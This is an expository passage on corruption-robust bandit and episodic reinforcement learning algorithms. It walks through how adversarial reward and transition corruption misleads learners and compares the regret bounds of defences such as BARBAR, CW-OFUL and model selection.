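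Their guarantees use a corruption budget C. The contamination fraction ε appears again at the end, as the share of rounds or episodes that an adversary may corrupt.

### Hiding 52 clicks

Suppose a website shows one of two ads in each of T = 1,000,000 rounds. Users click the better ad 60% of the time and the worse ad 40% of the time. An *optimistic* learner computes an upper limit for each ad's click rate, which is the average so far plus √(log T/n), where n is the number of times it has shown that ad. It shows the ad with the higher limit. An ad it has shown only a few times has a high limit, so the learner explores it.

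An adversary now hides every click on the better ad during its first 87 displays, about 52 clicks. The ad's observed average is then 0, and its upper limit is √(13.8/87), just under 0.4. With high probability, the other ad's upper limit stays above its true rate of 0.4, so the learner never shows the better ad again. The learner then loses 0.2 clicks per round, or almost 200,000 in total.

*Action elimination* is only slightly harder to fool. This learner shows the remaining ads in turn and gives each ad an interval that extends √(log T/n) on either side of its average. It drops an ad for good when the ad's interval lies entirely below another's. To get the better ad dropped, the adversary has to hide about 210 clicks over 346 displays.

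*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this problem, with click fraud as one of its examples. The paper assumes a weak adversary, and its C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward, whether or not the learner picks that action.

A learner could also treat all rewards as chosen by an adversary. Algorithms such as EXP3 do this, and they are robust to early corruption. But their guaranteed regret grows as √T even when the data are clean, while the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm grows only as log T.

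### Wider intervals and slower learners

If the learner knows C, it can add C/n to the width of each interval, because corruption of C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. With C = 210, the attack on the elimination learner then fails. The learner needs at most about 6,000 displays of each ad to identify the worse one, and it loses 1,200 clicks in the process.

When nobody attacks, the wider intervals that provide this protection delay the decision from about 1,400 displays of each ad to 4,600 and raise the regret from about 280 clicks to 900.

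To avoid most of that loss, Lykouris and colleagues run two elimination learners side by side. In each round, the slow learner chooses the action with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast one does. Each learns only from its own rounds. A weak adversary can't tell which learner will choose, so only about one unit of corruption reaches the slow one on average, and less than eight units do with probability at least 99%. When the slow learner drops an action, the fast one must drop it too. If the fast learner has then dropped every action, the website uses one that the slow learner still keeps.

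On clean data, this performs almost as well as ordinary elimination. Under attack, it can take C times as long to correct a mistake. In the example, the slow learner needs about 3,300 of its own rounds to reject the worse ad, and it gets only one round in 210, so the website shows mostly the worse ad for about 690,000 of the million rounds.

If C is unknown, the same idea works with about log₂ T learners, or 20 in the example. Learner ℓ plays about a 2^(−ℓ) fraction of the rounds, and when it eliminates an action, all faster learners drop that action too. Whatever C is, some learner is slow enough to encounter almost no corruption. Let A be the number of actions and Δ the gap between an action's average reward and the best one. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order A × C times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions, plus that same sum, which remains even without corruption.

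### Never dropping an action for good

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the product with a sum. Its algorithm, BARBAR, divides time into epochs that grow roughly fourfold. In each epoch, it estimates every action's gap from the previous epoch's data alone and plays the action a number of times proportional to 1/gap². It treats every gap in epoch m as at least about 2^(−m), which limits how often any action is played. Apparently bad actions still get a few plays in every epoch, and corruption in one epoch affects the estimates only for the next.

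With a failure probability of 1%, BARBAR's formula sets the first epoch at more than 21,000 rounds for the two ads. The algorithm draws the ads at random, so a weak adversary with a budget of 210 can shift an ad's average by only about 210/21,000 = 0.01, which is far too little to hide a gap of 0.2.

In general, corruption of C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds shifts the averages by order C_m/N_m. An inferior action then gets too many plays only if its true gap is about that small or smaller. The next epoch therefore loses at most about C_m/N_m per round because of the corruption. BARBAR's epochs can grow by a factor of up to 4A, so the loss is at most of order A × C_m. Summed over the epochs, this gives a regret of order

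AC + the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions,

up to logarithms. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR really does lose order AC.

The factor A arises because epoch lengths depend on observed rewards, which the adversary can manipulate. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) presents BARBAT, a successor to BARBAR that sets epoch lengths without using the rewards.

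No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average.

### From single actions to episodes

In an MDP, the adversary can corrupt transitions as well as rewards. This setting has no equivalent of EXP3, because when an adversary can choose new transitions in every episode, no learner can in general make its average loss shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore look for bounds that get gradually worse as C grows.

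Elimination doesn't transfer directly from bandits to episodic reinforcement learning. A bandit learner can safely pick at random among the actions it hasn't eliminated, but in an episode this may almost never lead to the states that matter. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions leads to a reward. Random choices find it about once in a million episodes, and until then the learner has no evidence for eliminating any action. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* proves that the regret of naive elimination can grow exponentially with the number of steps H.

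Optimism solves this problem by steering the learner towards unexplored states, but early corruption can mislead it. The paper combines optimism with action elimination. It runs several learners with increasing tolerance for corruption, and each acts optimistically among the actions that remain active. The slower learners have to supervise the faster ones, which requires additional estimates. An optimistic learner normally computes only upper limits on Q-values, but to rule out an action it also needs a lower limit on the value of a better one. The algorithm schedules the learners within and across episodes, and lets each use both its own data and the data from all of them.

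Here C is the number of corrupted episodes. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is of order

(C + 1) × (√(SAT) + SA(C + S)),

leaving out logarithms and powers of H. For ten states, two actions and a million episodes, this is about 4,700 with no corruption and 54,000 with ten corrupted episodes. If the best actions are much better than the others, a quantity that grows only with log T can replace √(SAT). The paper also covers linear MDPs with d features, where the bound is (C + 1) × √(dT) × (C + √A + d), again without logarithms and powers of H.

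### Treating each policy as an action

Chen and colleagues removed the multiplication by C with an adaptation of BARBAR. They treat every policy as one action of a bandit problem. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) policies, so the learner can't try them one by one.

The learner doesn't have to test each policy separately, because the same episodes provide information about many policies. The exploration routine collects data that let the learner simulate any policy afterwards. The number of episodes it needs to estimate every policy's value to within an error of a grows as the natural logarithm of the number of policies, divided by a². For 10^30 policies, that logarithm is only 69. Corruption of C adds an error of order Ca², since it is spread over roughly 1/a² episodes. If there is too much transition corruption, the routine fails to finish on time,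 and the learner restarts that part of the epoch.

Chen and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes separately for rewards (C_r) and transitions (C_p). In each episode, they count the largest change at each step over all states and actions. Leaving out everything except T and corruption, they prove two bounds:

- √T + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r) if the adversary must act before it sees the learner's policy
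- √T + (C_p + C_r)² if it can wait for the policy and each action.

If the weaker adversary corrupts only rewards, C_p is zero and the corruption term is C_r. If it corrupts transitions too, the term is quadratic, and the bound is vacuous once C exceeds about √T. The method is also computationally inefficient.

### Betting on several values of C

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives an efficient algorithm with regret √T + C for MDPs with few states, without requiring C to be known. The algorithm runs several learners, each designed for a certain level of corruption, and picks one at random in each episode. A learner has no guarantee if the actual corruption exceeds the level it was designed for, but setting that level too high makes it needlessly cautious and slows its learning.

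The algorithm can check these assumptions because each learner's guarantee limits how much reward it should lose. If one learner earns less than another by more than its guarantee and random variation allow, its assumed level must be too low, and the algorithm can stop relying on that learner. One suitable learner has regret of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC when its assumption is correct. In the ten-state example, ten units of corruption add 200 to this bound instead of multiplying it by 11.

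The paper assumes a weak adversary, and its definition of C is different again. For each episode, it takes the largest change the adversary can cause in the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, over all state-action pairs and all value estimates between 0 and 1, and multiplies that change by H.

In a linear MDP, a computationally inefficient algorithm still achieves a bound of √T + C. The efficient one replaces C with √(T × the sum of squared corruptions), which makes the bound at most order √((1 + C)T) when the corruption in each episode is bounded. For the same C, the new term is larger when the corruption is concentrated in fewer episodes. Corruption of 0.01 in every episode adds 0.01T to the bound, which equals C, while corruption of 1 in one episode out of a hundred adds 0.1T.

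### Less weight for unfamiliar samples

Elimination also has trouble when the available actions keep changing. A news site may have new articles to recommend every hour, so the learner cannot play any one action long enough to judge it. In a *linear contextual bandit*, each action has a vector x of d known features, and its expected reward is θ·x for an unknown vector θ. The learner can then use the rewards of old articles to predict those of new ones.

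According to *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), an adversary can make a standard learner for this problem choose any desired action in almost every round, with a total budget that grows only as log T.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, defend the learner with weights. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, does the following in each round:

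1. Estimate θ by weighted least squares on all past samples, with a small penalty on large values.
2. For each available action, compute an uncertainty u. This is large if the past samples say little about rewards in the direction of x.
3. Choose the action with the highest predicted reward plus β × u, where β sets the width of the confidence intervals.
4. Give the new sample the weight 1 if u is below a threshold α, and α/u otherwise.

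With one feature per action, u is one over the square root of the action's total weight, which starts at 1 because of the penalty. If α = 0.1, the first sample of an action gets a weight of 0.1. Later samples get more, and after about 180 samples each new one counts fully. The attack on the ads relied on the first few displays, which are the samples this rule gives the least weight.

As in the offline method with uncertainty weights, the weight doesn't depend on the reward, so the learner never has to decide which rewards are false.

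### Why C is added and not multiplied

The argument has two halves, and both use the rule that weight × uncertainty never exceeds α.

The first step is to bound how far corruption can move the estimate of θ. Measured on the scale of the uncertainties, a false amount c in one reward moves the estimate by at most |c| × weight × u, which is at most α|c|. Later samples only reduce the uncertainty, so this limit still holds. All the corruption together therefore moves the estimate by at most αC. Ordinary noise adds an error of order √d, so intervals with β of order √d + αC are wide enough. Without the weights, the limit for one sample would be |c| times a constant, and β would have to be of order √d + C.

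Second, an optimistic learner loses at most 2βu in a round, so its regret depends on the sum of the uncertainties. For the rounds with full weight, a standard result bounds this sum by order √(dT). In the other rounds, the weight is α/u, so u equals weight × u²/α. The sum of weight × u² is at most of order d, because each sample reduces the remaining uncertainty, so the sum of u over these rounds is at most of order d/α.

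Multiplying the two results gives a regret of order

(√d + αC) × (√(dT) + d/α).

Setting α = √d/C makes αC equal to √d, so the first factor is of order √d and the regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, both terms are 10,000. For the unweighted method, C√T alone would be a million, which is the most the learner could lose if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

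He and colleagues allow a strong adversary, and their C counts only the changes to rewards the learner receives. Earlier lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors.

### What a strong adversary hides from a learner that doesn't know C

CW-OFUL needs C to set α. An analyst who doesn't know C can use a guess C̄ instead. If C̄ is at least C, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄, but if it is too low, the learner may lose a constant amount in every round. Guessing √T keeps the regret at order d√T and covers any budget up to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

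He et al. prove that this is about as good as possible. Any algorithm whose regret on clean data is at most R can suffer regret proportional to T when C is of order R/d.

The reason is that a learner with low regret on clean data rarely tries actions that look bad. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions and its regret on clean data is at most 1,000 over a million rounds. If the first action gives a reward of 0.5 and the second gives 0.25, the learner tries the second at most 4,000 times on average. Now suppose the second action really gives 0.75. A strong adversary can subtract 0.5 each time the learner tries it, changing the rewards by about 2,000 in total. The learner sees the same data as before and loses 0.25 in almost every round, or about 249,000 in total.

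A weak adversary would have to plan this change in every round, which takes a budget of 500,000. This explains how model selection can succeed without knowing C. He et al. note that combining CW-OFUL with model selection also gives d√T + dC when C is unknown, as long as C counts the largest planned change in each round.

### Changing rewards and flipped preferences

CW-OFUL assumes that θ stays fixed. In an *adversarial* linear bandit, θ may change in every round, and regret compares the learner with the best single action. Strong corruption adds to the adversary's power even here, because the corrupted reward can depend on the action the learner has just drawn. Algorithms for adversarial linear bandits rely on importance weighting, which lets a strong adversary do great damage by corrupting the rewards of rarely chosen actions.

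The best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues, was of order √(d³T) + dC. Di and Gu reduce it to √(dT log A) + dC for A actions and a known C. With ten features, 100 actions and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 6,800. Di and Gu's algorithm uses a radius for each action, instead of the inverse of its probability, to control how strongly a corrupted reward can affect the action's estimated value. The radii never shrink, and a bonus based on them offsets the remaining errors.

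For general action sets, Di and Gu replace the set with a fine grid of actions and obtain regret of order d√T + dC, the same as for a fixed θ. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and finding an efficient algorithm with this rate remains an open problem.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies uncertainty weights to preferences that people give during learning. After each episode, someone says whether it was better than a fixed reference episode. A strong adversary sees the verdict and may flip it, up to C times in T episodes. The learner gets only one verdict per episode, so it can't detect a false one by asking again. It sets each weight before the verdict arrives, as in CW-OFUL, so it doesn't penalise honest minority verdicts as trimming by likelihood does.

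The objective is the average reward over the worst share q of episodes, known as *conditional value at risk*. If the transitions are known, the leading terms of the regret are of order

(d/s) × √(T/q) + dC/(sq).

Here s is the smallest rate at which a difference in reward changes the probability of a preference. It is about 0.2 if preferences follow the usual logistic curve and no episode differs from the reference by more than 1. Looking only at the worst tenth of episodes multiplies the first term by about 3 but the corruption term by 10, because an error in the reward model may fall entirely on those episodes. The learner needs an upper limit on C. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting consistently gave lower regret than the same method without weights.

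An additive bound isn't always available. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies bandits that must also respect limits such as a spending cap, when corruption affects the observed spending. It proves a regret bound of order √T + C when the learner sees what every action would have cost, and √T + C√T when it sees only the cost of the action it took.

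### From a budget to a fraction

An adversary who corrupts a constant share ε of the rounds, by at most 1 each, has a budget of C = εT. Dividing the regret by T gives the average loss per round. A regret of √T + C becomes 1/√T + ε, which approaches ε as T grows, and a regret of √((1 + C)T) becomes about √ε.

The table applies this to the bounds for episodes and adds filtered policy gradient (FPG), which runs SEVER on each batch of episodes. The table keeps only the factors T, C and ε. The numbers are for a million episodes and ε = 1%, so C = 10,000.

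| Learner | Regret | Average loss | Example | Efficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism with elimination, few states | C√T + C² | ε√T + ε²T | no information | yes |
| Policy elimination, few states | √T + C² | ε²T | no information | no |
| Model selection, few states | √T + C | ε | 0.01 | yes |
| Model selection, linear MDP | √((1 + C)T) | √ε | 0.1 | yes |
| Model selection, linear MDP | √T + C | ε | 0.01 | no |
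| FPG, linear Q-functions | – | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | yes |

The first two bounds become useless for any constant ε, because the average loss they allow grows with T. Over a million episodes, they are informative only if ε is below about 0.1%.

The model-selection and FPG results cover different problems, so they aren't directly comparable even though model selection's looks much better. FPG's result holds against a strong adversary, while model selection's assumes a weak one. CW-OFUL achieves order dε against a strong adversary, but only for one-step decisions and with C known.

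The range of the rewards matters even more. FPG's bound holds for false rewards of any size, while the model-selection paper assumes they stay within the normal range. Under that assumption, ordinary natural policy gradient also achieves √ε, the same power of ε as the efficient method for linear MDPs.

In other respects, FPG has the easier task. It has a reset distribution, whereas the model-selection learner has to find the important states. Without a reset distribution, the policy-gradient bound worsens to ε^(1/7). FPG's guarantee also covers only the policy it returns, while regret includes the reward lost during learning. But FPG assumes only that each policy's Q-function is linear, which is weaker than assuming a linear MDP.

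The model-selection paper also measures reward and corruption on different scales. An episode's total reward is at most 1, but one fully corrupted episode can add as much as 2H to C, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 50 steps, corrupting 1% of the episodes can make C as large as T, the number of episodes. The bound √T + C then allows the learner to lose all the available reward, even before the factors for states and actions are included.
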